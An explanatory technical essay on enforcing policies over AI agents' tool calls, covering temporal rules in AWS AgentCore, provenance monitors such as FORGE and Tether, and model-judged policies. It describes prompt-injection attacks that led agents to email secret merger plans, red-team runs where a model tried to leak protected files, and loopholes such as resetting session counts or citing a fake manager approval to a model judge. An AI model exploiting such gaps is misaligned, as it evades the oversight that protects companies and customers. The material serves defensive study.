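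No set of laws is enough for the full logic. Each event in a log can record an instruction and two counter values. A formula can then require the first event to be the start of a two-counter machine's run, each later event to follow from the previous one by one of the machine's instructions, and the last event to be `halt`. Some log satisfies this formula exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether a rule containing it could ever apply. This holds despite Cedar's 64-bit limit on numbers, because text fields can link events into a chain of any length, as in the proof about comparing Datalog policies.

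Most of the rules in AWS's examples are far simpler than this formula. Some temporal conditions only test whether an event matching the current request occurred in a certain window. One event is enough to make such a condition true, and removing other events can't make a false condition true. To compare two policies that use only these conditions, a solver therefore needs to consider only histories with at most one event per condition. AgentCore allows 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators in each, so two versions of an engine's policies contain at most 150 conditions. The solver can cover histories of up to 150 events with a large but finite formula.

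Conditions on counts and totals need longer histories. It takes four refunds to meet the condition "more than three refunds", and reaching a total of 50,000 takes at least 100 refunds if each is at most 500. A solver might also return a history that the policy would never have allowed. That would be a false alarm, but if the solver found no difference in any history, the comparison would still be a valid proof.

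For simple conditions, then, the loss comes mainly from missing tools, and undecidability becomes unavoidable only as rules use more of the logic. AWS may already be supplying some of those tools with the Greenlight solver, which, according to Dickson, examines different orders of tool calls. NVIDIA will face the same problem, since Raman lists both a policy prover and temporal policies among OpenShell's upcoming features.

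Until such tools are common, authors depend on testing, and even AWS's examples contain mistakes that tests would catch. AWS's article on securing agents presents seven policies for an agent that manages investments. One is supposed to cap the total value of trades at 60,000 dollars, but it adds up a field from price lookups instead. Another is supposed to stop the agent from trading if no adviser has interacted with it for 15 minutes, but it uses `unless` where it needs `when`, so it permits trades only if no adviser has interacted with the agent in that time. AgentCore can record a temporal policy's verdicts without enforcing them, which gives a company a chance to notice such a reversal.

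### Sessions, time windows and policy changes

AgentCore restricts how much history a rule can use. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives these limits:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |

The engine deletes older events, so Chloe's approval on Friday can't support a refund on Monday. Time windows also move forward continuously, so a rule can allow five transfers in any 24 hours but can't reset the count at midnight. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to calendar time.

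The engine also looks only at events in the current *session*, a series of calls that share an ID and a user. The calling program chooses the ID. If it starts a new session, the history is empty, and the effect depends on the rule:

| Rule | Effect of a new session |
|---|---|
| Permit a refund if an approval came first | The engine refuses the refund until there is a new approval |
| Forbid a fourth refund within an hour | The agent can make three more refunds |
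| Forbid refunds above a total | The total starts again from zero |

An empty history makes permissions stricter and prohibitions weaker, just as missing facts do in Datalog. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is therefore not a security control against a determined caller. Ana's agent could pay 400 in one session and 400 in another. If a fixed program that the model can't influence assigned the session IDs, the agent couldn't reset its own count. That wouldn't help if Ana legitimately had two sessions open, or if helpers with their own sessions took over the work.

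AgentCore has a separate limit that applies to each user across sessions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* says the limit can cap requests, model tokens and how long connections stay open, over periods of a second or a minute. It doesn't count money, so a company that wants a daily cap on refunds per customer has to keep the total in its payment system and either supply it as a fact or have that system enforce the cap.

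An agent's history is also lost when someone adds or updates a temporal policy. The engine ends all active sessions, and the next call in each one fails with an error. The agent then has to start a new session with an empty log. This prevents the engine from applying new rules to events recorded under old ones, but it also means that Chloe has to approve r17 again and that an agent that had used up its allowance gets a new one.

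AgentCore's temporal policies also require the gateway and all its targets to be in the same AWS account and region. If a request passes through software that the company runs itself, that software must forward a token that links the request to the session.

### What a monitor can enforce by looking at the past

Better operators and longer windows would lift some of these restrictions, but others apply to every monitor that blocks an agent's calls. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out what such a monitor can enforce. He described the monitor as a *security automaton*, a machine that moves between states as it observes a program's actions. If the current state has no transition for the next action, the monitor stops the program.

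The rule that an approval is good for one refund needs two states:

| State | The agent's next step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Obtains an approval for r17 | Move to "approved" |
| Approved | Issues r17 | Allow it and move to "no approval" |
| No approval | Issues r17 | No transition, so the monitor blocks the call |

An automaton can have infinitely many states, so it can also keep a running total. But it has to evaluate each action based on what has happened so far. Schneider concluded that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which say that something bad never happens. A run that violates such a property does so at some first moment, such as the third transfer of 2,000 dollars, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

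No finite log can prove that an agent has broken the rule "The agent must eventually tell the customer about the refund", because an agent that hasn't written to the customer after a week might still do so the next day. Properties of this kind are called *liveness properties*. If a monitor stopped the agent for not having written yet, the agent could never comply with the rule.

When a rule sets a deadline, such as telling the customer within 24 hours, the log shows any violation as soon as the time is up. A monitor that can only block calls still can't prevent the violation, because there may be no call to block at that moment. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies monitors that can also cause actions. Which policies a monitor can enforce depends on which actions it can block and which it can cause. A monitor with access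 to the mail system could send the message itself just before the deadline.

The company can also turn part of the obligation into a rule about the past, by forbidding any new refund while the customer hasn't been told about an earlier one. Dogwood can express this with `since`, in a rule that applies if a refund has finished and the agent has sent no message after it. The agent then has to write to the customer before it can issue another refund. But if r17 is the last refund of the day, the agent can stop without telling the customer.

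AWS plans to add liveness properties to Dogwood, according to InfoQ. To enforce them, a monitor would need responses beyond "allow" and "deny", such as alerting a person when an obligation is unmet at the end of a session.

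## Writing rules about where data came from

A log of an agent's calls records what happened and in what order, but not which events influenced the next action. Some rules depend on that influence. Suppose Ana's agent is about to email somebody outside the company. An email based on a public price list is harmless. One based on a customer's payment records may be too, since the customer may have asked for them. But if the email draws on both the payment records and a document from a stranger, the stranger may have used the document to control which records the agent sends and who receives them.

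A rule about the log could forbid outside emails once the agent has read both files. But if several helpers share the log, this rule also blocks a helper that has read neither file and only sends out the price list.

There are too many forbidden routes for the company to describe each one instead. Sistla and colleagues tried this approach in Dogwood. One rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from a confidential one. If the agent copies the file twice, the company needs a second rule that joins the two copies, because Dogwood has no recursion. With three ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them matches a chain of five.

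Recursive rules over a graph solve both problems. Each event is a node, and an edge from one event to a later one means that the first may have influenced the second. The graph records an action's *provenance*, the earlier inputs and events that may have shaped it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, connects this approach to information-flow control, a branch of computer security dating from the 1970s that studies where data is allowed to travel.

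### From recorded events to a denied email

FORGE, the Datalog monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, adds a small piece of code wherever an agent calls its model or runs a tool. This code records each new event and the earlier events that went into it. Here is their main example, adapted to Ana's company:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ana asks the agent to answer a supplier | |
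| e2 | The agent calls `read_file` on the supplier's document | e1 |
| e3 | The tool returns the document | e2 |
| e4 | The agent calls `read_file` on the payment records | e1, e2, e3 |
| e5 | The tool returns the records | e4 |
| e6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside address | e1 to e5 |

The policy marks e3 as untrusted and e5 as sensitive, for example because of the folders the files came from. Recursive rules then carry these labels along the edges:

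```
tainted(E)    :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E)    :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

has_secret(E) :- sensitive_input(E).
has_secret(E) :- depends_on(E, F), has_secret(F).

forbid(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

An event is *tainted* if untrusted input may have influenced it. The engine reaches its verdict on the email in four rounds:

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `tainted(e3)`, `has_secret(e5)` |
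| 2 | `tainted(e4)`, `tainted(e6)`, `has_secret(e6)` |
| 3 | `tainted(e5)`, `forbid(e6)` |
| 4 | None |

The monitor blocks the email before it leaves and sends the agent the reason. If the document had come from a trusted folder, no event would be tainted and this rule wouldn't apply. The engine also marks e5 as tainted, even though the payment records are genuine, because the supplier's document may have influenced the agent's decision to open them.

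Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. The agent had to summarise a document and email the summary. In the attack, the document contained a fake compliance audit notice with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule in force, the monitor blocked all six attempts, and the agent still completed a harmless email task in every trial. The test used a single attack text, but the rule doesn't depend on the text, so rewording the notice wouldn't get the email through.

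### Extra and missing edges

The graph can't show exactly what influenced a model. Each time the agent calls the model, it sends the conversation so far, and any sentence in it could affect the answer. FORGE therefore adds an edge from every message in that conversation to the model's next message. For a single agent with one continuous conversation, these edges add little information beyond what a log would provide. They are more useful when several agents work separately and exchange only some messages.

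Many of these edges represent no real influence. If Ana's agent has read the supplier's document and the payment records, the rule also blocks a later email that contains only the public price list. But if the edges that lead from e3 to e6 are missing, the engine can't derive `tainted(e6)` and allows the email with the payment records.

For rules that look for an approval, as noted earlier, the effects are reversed:

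| Rule | An extra edge can | A missing edge can |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid an email influenced by untrusted and secret data | Block a harmless email | Let a leak through |
| Permit an action if an approval is in its history | Let an unrelated approval count | Block an approved action |
| Forbid publishing code unless a security scan followed each edit | Let an unscanned edit count as scanned | Block code that passed the scan |

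The last rule comes from a test of FORGE with a coding agent. An edit counts as scanned if it may have influenced a later scan that passed. But in one continuous conversation every edit may have influenced every later scan, including a scan of a different folder. The rule as printed doesn't check which files the scanner examined, so a company that copied it should add that condition.

A policy can also limit which edges count. In another test, five agents worked together to assess the side effects of medicines. One agent needed approval before it could query the US drug regulator's database, and FORGE accepted an approval only if it belonged to that agent's current session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They answered the medical question correctly in every trial, with or without FORGE.

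Missing edges are harder to notice. FORGE doesn't record events in code it isn't attached to, such as a tool that opens its own network connection. It can also miss events when a single method starts several tasks at once. Stored memory is another likely gap, because an agent may save a note about a stranger's text and act on it days later.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that searches an agent's completed run for such influences, including delayed ones and ones that keep none of the original wording. On 400 test scenarios, 92.1% of the influences it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that attaches security labels to data. The researchers built the test set around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint targets, so the gap may be smaller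 elsewhere. Because NeuroTaint examines only completed runs, it can't block an email.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) records the sources of each argument in a tool call and treats any listed source that doesn't match a known event as hostile. It therefore fails closed when a record is broken, but not when no record was made.

### Checking each argument separately

A policy engine can avoid some needless denials by checking the source of each argument in a call, instead of the whole conversation behind it. If Ana asks her agent to write to a particular supplier, the address comes from her, even if the agent has since read a stranger's document.

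Palumbo and colleagues wrote such a policy for AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the results of tool calls. If untrusted text may have influenced a message, the message's destination must appear in the user's request or another trusted source. The user must also have requested the kind of effect, such as a deletion, and with few exceptions the policy checks the specific target too.

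Targets are difficult to check when the user describes them indirectly. Suppose Ana writes "delete the largest file". Every file name in the folder listing has the same source, so provenance can't identify the right one. The policy therefore finds the largest file in the listing and compares its name with the one in the agent's call.

This check alone has a loophole. After deleting the largest file, the agent can list the folder again, and the second-largest file is now the largest. A search that returns only one file also makes that file the largest in the results. The policy closes the loophole by denying the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing the agent has seen.

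The researchers compared this policy with the rules of FIDES, which they rewrote for FORGE. Those rules deny every consequential call once the conversation contains untrusted content. They also tested a simple filter, in which a model reads the user's request and selects the tools the agent may use. All four configurations in the table repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which makes the agent less likely to follow hidden instructions. Each configuration went through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times, using GPT-4o, another old model:

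| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with rules about arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

With argument checks, the agent completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks as it did under the FIDES rules, and attacks were almost as rare. This compares only the policies and leaves out FIDES's ability to hide untrusted results from the model.

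Even with FORGE's better policy, the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than with the repeated request alone. It completed more of them with the tool filter, which already stopped most attacks. The 3.1% and 0.9% understate FORGE's advantage over the filter, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when the monitor blocked every harmful call. Without those cases, FORGE's figure falls to 0.2% (10 of 4,745 runs). In all 10, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE didn't check.

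Rules about arguments also depend on recognising where a value came from, and FORGE often does this by looking for the value in the user's request. *AGATE* (2026) tested a similar defence on 153 recorded attack chains and found that such comparisons are less reliable when a model rewrites a value or reuses text for a legitimate purpose.

### Customer service, speed and translated policies

A second large experiment tested ordinary business rules. τ²-Bench simulates customers who want to change flights or return purchases. Palumbo and colleagues turned its written policies into Datalog and ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with each of three models, which newer ones have since replaced. The agents received the written policy in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of enforcing it. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded:

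| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The improvement came from tasks in which FORGE blocked a call and the agent then corrected itself. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one of a model's calls, average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while on the rest it stayed at 84.8%. FORGE blocked Gemini's calls on only two airline tasks, so it could do little to improve Gemini's results.

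These scores don't reflect the full benefit, because τ²-Bench mostly grades the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

The airline rules also accept approvals too broadly. They require the customer's confirmation before a booking, but a "yes" anywhere in the conversation satisfies them, even one about another reservation.

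The check itself takes very little time. With 32 agents working at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 measured at the agent. In a separate test on a fixed graph, the monitor handled about 24,000 verdicts a second. Denials take longer because the agent has to call the model again. The average airline trial grew from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and the average AgentDojo run grew from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds with the rules about arguments.

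Writing the rules takes more effort, so Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the airline policy five times. On three tasks that the model hadn't been given, agents succeeded in all 15 trials under the handwritten policy and in 10 to 15 under the translated ones. In seven of the eight failures, the translated rules blocked a cancellation that they should have allowed. The researchers had compared the translated rules with the same model's judgements on recorded runs, but those runs contained no valid cancellation, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed.

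### Foreign functions and the termination guarantee

Pure Datalog is decidable, but FORGE uses the Soufflé engine, which is Turing-complete, and lets its rules call foreign functions. Datalog's decidability therefore doesn't guarantee that FORGE always reaches a verdict, though Palumbo and colleagues write that it does.

One of these functions, `llm_check`, sends a text to a language model with a question about it. The researchers used it in a personal assistant made up of separate agents for a man called Alex and the people he deals with. When his manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, the first reply mentioned his doctor's appointments and a dinner with his parents. A forbidding rule used `llm_check` to detect that the reply gave reasons, and FORGE blocked it. The second reply listed only when Alex was busy or free, and FORGE let it through.

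This rule isn't recursive, and it only tests text already in the request, so the engine makes a finite number of calls. The recursive rules shown above follow edges between recorded events and create no new values. A policy built this way finishes if every foreign function returns an answer. A policy could run forever if a recursive rule passed the output of a foreign function back into the same function, for example to keep rewriting a text.

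A call to a language model can hang, so it needs a time limit. Because a prohibition depends on `llm_check`, a monitor that treated a missing answer as "no" would release the reply. To fail closed, the monitor has to deny the action when the call times out.

Soufflé's documentation adds the stricter requirement that a function return the same value whenever it receives the same input. Soufflé doesn't guarantee correct execution otherwise. A language model can give different answers to the same question, but storing its first answer and reusing it would meet the requirement.

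So FORGE guarantees termination only under conditions that the policy's author has to check. A policy can also terminate and still give the wrong answer. If `llm_check` overlooks a cleverly worded reference to the doctor, Alex's manager will read it. Palumbo and colleagues describe the error rate under attack as an open problem. Their AgentDojo policy also uses a foreign function, to determine which effects the user asked for, but it limits this danger by giving that function only the user's original request, which the attacker can't write.

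### Tether's labels on files

FORGE works best when the monitor has information about what each tool does. It often lacks this information for a command line, and Tether, which Sistla and colleagues presented in November 2026, addresses this case. While a command runs in a disposable copy of the file system, Tether observes the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It uses these calls to infer a sequence of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even if what the program wrote is unrelated to what it read.

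Tether keeps a current label for each file and another for the agent's *context*, everything the agent has seen, so it doesn't need a graph of past events for its verdicts. Each label has a confidentiality level, from "public" through "internal" and "sensitive" to "secret", and an integrity level, "trusted" or "untrusted". When Tether combines two labels, it keeps the more restrictive level of each kind.

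| Inferred action | Change of labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file into the context | The context's label combines with the file's |
| Write from the context to a file | The file's label combines with the context's |
| Copy one file to another | The destination gets the source's label, combined with that of the destination's folder |
| Upload a file | None, but the policy checks the labels first |

Suppose an agent may send status reports to an outside website but not the company's inventory. It copies the inventory through a temporary file:

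| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy `servers.csv`, which is sensitive, to `tmp.csv` | `tmp.csv` becomes sensitive |
| Copy `tmp.csv` to `report.txt` | `report.txt` becomes sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | Denied |
| Copy a public template to `status.txt` | `status.txt` is public |
| Upload `status.txt` | Allowed |

A single rule against uploading sensitive files covers chains of copies of any length, because each copy keeps the label. The agent can still upload `status.txt`, because copying the inventory did not bring the inventory's contents into the agent's context. If the agent had displayed the inventory on screen, its context would have become sensitive, and the policy the researchers tested would have blocked all later uploads to outside websites. Tether has no action that lowers the context's label, although the researchers say one would be easy to add.

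Keeping only current labels saves storage but loses information. If the company discovers that a document from last week was untrusted, FORGE can apply new rules to its saved graph, but Tether's labels don't show which later files the document influenced.

### What Lean proves and what remains assumed

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language and monitor in Lean. Tether runs the same definitions that its proofs cover, whereas Cedar's Lean proofs cover only a model of its engine.

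Some of the proofs hold for every policy. Adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial by another rule in the same policy. If a policy requires a second policy, no rule can bypass it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

Other proofs concern the 24-rule policy that the researchers used in their tests. It satisfies seven guarantees after any number of actions. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if the context contains none at the start. The core of the argument is short:

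1. At the start, the context's confidentiality is at most "sensitive".
2. Only two actions can raise it: reading a local resource and receiving data from the network.
3. The policy permits both only if the source is at most "sensitive".
4. Combining two labels that are at most "sensitive" gives another that is at most "sensitive".

Therefore, no permitted action can raise the context above "sensitive", however long the agent runs. Another guarantee is that sensitive data can reach only the local network and the application's own services. Lean's kernel checks every step of the proofs, so they are no weaker for having been written by a language model.

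The proofs cover only what happens after Tether has translated the system calls into abstract actions. If Tether misses a copy, the file keeps its old label and every later verdict can be wrong. The company also has to label its files correctly and trust the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean itself.

Sistla and colleagues tested the translation instead of proving it correct. Their software generated random chains of file operations, carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands, and compared Tether's labels and verdict with the correct ones. In a separate test, a model tried to leak or change protected files. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. The model had only ten tasks, and the test excluded actions that Tether can't trace.

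### Tether's measured results

The main experiment replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers gave the same runs to Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command, here Claude Sonnet 5:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
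| Auto Mode with its usual rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts. When Auto Mode was given Tether's policy as text, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether but let more attacks through, partly because it applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently.

Fifty of Tether's 74 false alarms concerned edits to protected files the task hadn't asked for, and 7 concerned websites the task hadn't mentioned. The researchers consider these denials correct. The other 17 are inherent to watching system calls. A command that searches every file for a word also opens the secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them.

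The experiment favours Tether in two ways. The 344 attacks include only those whose actions Tether can trace. The researchers also revised the policy repeatedly after trying it on benchmark runs, so it will probably raise more false alarms, and may miss some attacks, on tasks it wasn't adjusted for.

Tracking the flow of data does not reveal every attack. An agent allowed to edit a program can add a harmful line without reading a secret or contacting a forbidden website. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, which rules about labels cannot provide.

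## Limiting general-purpose code in a policy check

Some checks need more than rules about fields, events and labels. A company may want to know what a script will do to a server, or whether a customer asked for the refund the agent is about to issue. These checks require ordinary code or a language model, neither of which is guaranteed to finish or to give the right answer. Developers contain this risk in four ways: they check each operation of a script separately, let simple rules call ordinary functions, pass requests to a second engine, or have a language model decide.

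### Checking each operation of a script

Suppose Ana's agent has to search a server's logs for failed refunds. It has no tool for this, so it writes a script. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, an open-source system that runs such scripts. They are written in Rhai, a small language that has loops and functions but can't access files or networks on its own. For that, a script has to call functions that Rex supplies, and each function uses Cedar to check whether the action is allowed before performing it.

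In AWS's example for Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), a script writes a greeting to a file and then reads it back, but the policy permits only opening and reading. Rex stops the script at its first line and reports which operation it blocked. Once the server's owner, who controls the policy, adds `create` and `write` to it, the same script runs to the end. In one setup from Rex's documentation, the owner embeds the policy in a fixed command, and the caller can supply only the script.

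With this design, nobody has to analyse the script, because it can affect the server only through operations that Cedar permits, whatever it computes. Software can still compare two versions of the Cedar policy.

However, the script may never finish. Rhai's *Maximum Number of Operations* warns that infinite loops are easy to write and that the language sets no limit on operations by default. A loop that doesn't touch the server won't trigger a Cedar check.

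Rex blocks an operation only when the script reaches it, so earlier operations have already taken effect. If the policy lets a script delete an old configuration file but not create the new one, the server ends up with neither. Permitted operations can also be harmful in combination. A script that is allowed to read customer records and send web requests can send the records to a stranger, because Cedar evaluates the two operations separately. Freestone (2026), in *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security*, praises the control over operations but says that data security is the more important problem and that Rex does not solve it.

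### Letting rules call ordinary functions

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced, puts general-purpose code inside the policy. A rule for Ana's agent could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    is_over_500
    !approved_by_manager
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

An AgentSpec rule names an event, some conditions and a response. Each condition is a Python function that returns true or false. If all the conditions hold, AgentSpec carries out the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, take a prepared action, or have the agent's model reconsider. If no rule has all its conditions met, the action goes ahead, so forgetting to write a rule can leave an action unchecked.

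The rules have no loops, and anyone can see which of them apply to refunds. But the function `approved_by_manager` could contact a web service or run forever, and by Rice's theorem no tool can always determine which inputs such a function accepts. An auditor therefore has to read every function, as with the foreign functions that FORGE's rules can call.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes programs, a simulated household robot and a self-driving car. They gave the programming agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases, of which the rules flagged 333. Another 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not produced the flaw it was told to produce. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. About a sixth of the flagged programs proved harmless on inspection, and the researchers let them run.

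Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, at rates of up to 79%. With AgentSpec it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are weak evidence of how well AgentSpec would handle risks that nobody has described.

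OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, also wrote a set of rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs it hadn't seen and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. The figures for the robot are inconsistent. The paper gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, but also calls it their precision and reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases caught, so at least one of these labels is wrong.

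Some of o1's rules were too narrow and others too broad. One rule recognised only the sensitive files named in its examples. Another was meant to prevent dangerous spills but banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

Conditions that check a program's text can also miss what the program does. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting deletions by looking for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but a program that assembles the command from two pieces of text, or deletes the file in some other way, would pass. Rex doesn't have this problem because it checks the deletion itself.

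Researchers varied the design in 2026. Reddy and colleagues built airline checks that compare each change with the live database, and Mondl and colleagues had newer models write Cedar policies instead of Python functions.

### Passing requests to a second engine

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, combines simple rules with interchangeable external engines. Each simple rule compares one field with a fixed value and has a priority. The policy engine tries these rules from the highest priority down, and the first match decides. If none matches, it calls an external engine, such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar. If that returns no decision, a default action applies, which is "allow" unless changed.

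A company can therefore keep its existing Rego or Cedar policies and use simple rules for simple cases. But a guarantee that holds for one engine may not hold for the whole system, depending on which engine is consulted first. Suppose a simple rule is checked first and allows any call with an amount of at most 500. Refunds of 500 or less then never reach Cedar, so a Cedar rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old has no effect on them. Analysis software could correctly prove that the Cedar policy permits no refunds on these older orders, but the agent would still issue the small ones.

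The draft also treats errors inconsistently. One part requires the engine to deny an action after any unexpected error, including an error communicating with an external engine. Another part requires the toolkit to skip any engine that returns an error message as its result and, if all of them fail, to apply the default action. If Cedar is unavailable, r17 could therefore be refused or allowed depending on how a programmer chose to report the failure. Setting the default to "deny" removes the difference.

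Even the simple rules can be slow, because they can match text against regular expressions (patterns such as "starts with exec_"), and some matching programs take exponential time on certain patterns. Microsoft recommends considering this risk when patterns come from untrusted sources. The specification also warns that a compromised agent could alter the facts if the software collecting them runs in the same process. For high-security uses, it recommends evaluating the policy in a separate process or signing the facts.

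### Asking a model for the verdict

Google's semantic governance policies, available as a preview in November 2026, use a language model as the judge. An administrator writes a rule in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds of more than 75 dollars. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, the judge reads this rule directly, with no software translating it into a policy language, along with the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call. If the judge refuses the call, the gateway replaces it with a denial message.

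The judge also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, even if the administrator has written no rules. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email, the judge should refuse the call. None of the rule languages discussed so far can express "what the user asked for" without similar help from a model.

However, the judge may give different verdicts on the same request. In *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes a Google engineer who says that verdicts "may vary" and recommends using the feature alongside other controls. The judge also doesn't examine streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so the agent has to call its model without streaming.

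The judge also does not look up facts, so it does not verify that an approval mentioned in the conversation was actually given. In an example from Google's advice on writing rules, a marketing campaign needs a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval. Google Cloud presents this as correct behaviour, and it may be acceptable if the company trusts its users. But Ana could get r17 through in the same way by writing that Chloe had approved it.

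No solver can compare two versions of an English rule. Google instead offers a dry-run mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows the log of one refund check, which used 1,859 tokens, the units of text that models process. The log includes the judge's reason for its verdict, but that reason doesn't determine the judge's next verdict.

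The four designs leave different parts of the decision open to analysis:

| Design | What gives repeatable answers | What software can analyse | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex | Cedar's verdict on each operation | The Cedar policy | Rex's functions, and the combined effect of permitted operations |
| AgentSpec | The matching of rules to events, and any function that reads only its inputs | The structure of the rules | Every Python function |
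| Microsoft's toolkit | The simple rules, Cedar, and Rego policies that don't read outside data | Each Cedar policy separately | The collected facts, the order of consultation and the default |
| Google's policies | Which rules apply to which tool | Almost nothing about the verdicts | The judge and the statements in the conversation |

The general-purpose part of a policy check needs less trust if it can only block actions. Suppose a refund goes through only if both Cedar and Google's judge permit it. A mistaken judge can then block valid refunds, but it can't release one that Cedar forbids, so a proof that the Cedar policy never permits an unapproved refund over 500 still holds for the whole system. If either could permit a refund alone, the proof would no longer hold for the whole system, because the judge could release a refund that Cedar forbids.

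### Step budgets, timeouts and cost estimates

None of this guarantees that a check will finish. Rhai's *Limiting Run Time* cites the halting problem to explain why there is no general way to know whether a script will end. A developer who needs an answer from the check therefore has to limit its run time.

A *step budget* limits the number of operations a script can run. Rhai, for example, adds 1 to a counter for each operation and ends the script with an error once the counter passes the maximum. A *wall-clock timeout* limits the elapsed time. With a timeout, the verdict depends on the server's load, because a busy server may run out of time on a request that it would have answered in time when less busy. A step budget gives the same result on any machine, but it doesn't limit the time a script spends waiting for a web service, because the whole call can count as one step.

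A timeout also needs a way to interrupt the running code. Rhai can call a function in the host program after each operation, and that function can end the script. The function can't run until the current operation finishes, so each call to an outside service needs its own timeout.

A *static cost estimate* is a worst-case step count calculated before a policy takes effect. If a condition takes 5 steps for each approval and a refund can have at most 100 approvals, the condition takes at most 500 steps. The company then knows in advance that it fits the budget.

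Kubernetes uses budgets and estimates for rules in Common Expression Language, whose nested loops can be slow. Its documentation defines a hardware-independent cost unit. A comparison counts as 1 unit, and writing out a list counts as at least 40. Matching a regular expression counts as roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text, the worst case for the matching software that Kubernetes uses. That software avoids the exponential running times that can occur with other matching software.

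| Limit in Kubernetes | Cost units | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| One expression | 1,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| The conditions that decide whether a policy applies | 2,500,000 | 0.25 seconds |
| All expressions that one policy applies to an object | 10,000,000 | 1 second |

If an expression exceeds its computation budget, Kubernetes stops it and reports an error. For some kinds of rule, it also estimates the worst-case computation when somebody submits the rule, and rejects the rule if the estimate is too high.

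Both methods depend on assigning the right number of units to each operation. A Kubernetes expression can check with the server whether a user has a certain permission. Developers deliberately set each check at about 350,000 units so that an expression could make only two. In the bug report *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, cici37 (2024) gave an example that made ten. It should have used 3.5 million units and failed, but it passed because Kubernetes had not connected the list of unit values for these functions and counted each check as 1 unit.

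The mistake was hard to correct because companies might already depend on policies that exceeded the intended limit. The developers also couldn't easily find those policies, because the amount of computation a policy uses depends on the object it checks. Kubernetes eventually added a switch for the stricter counting.

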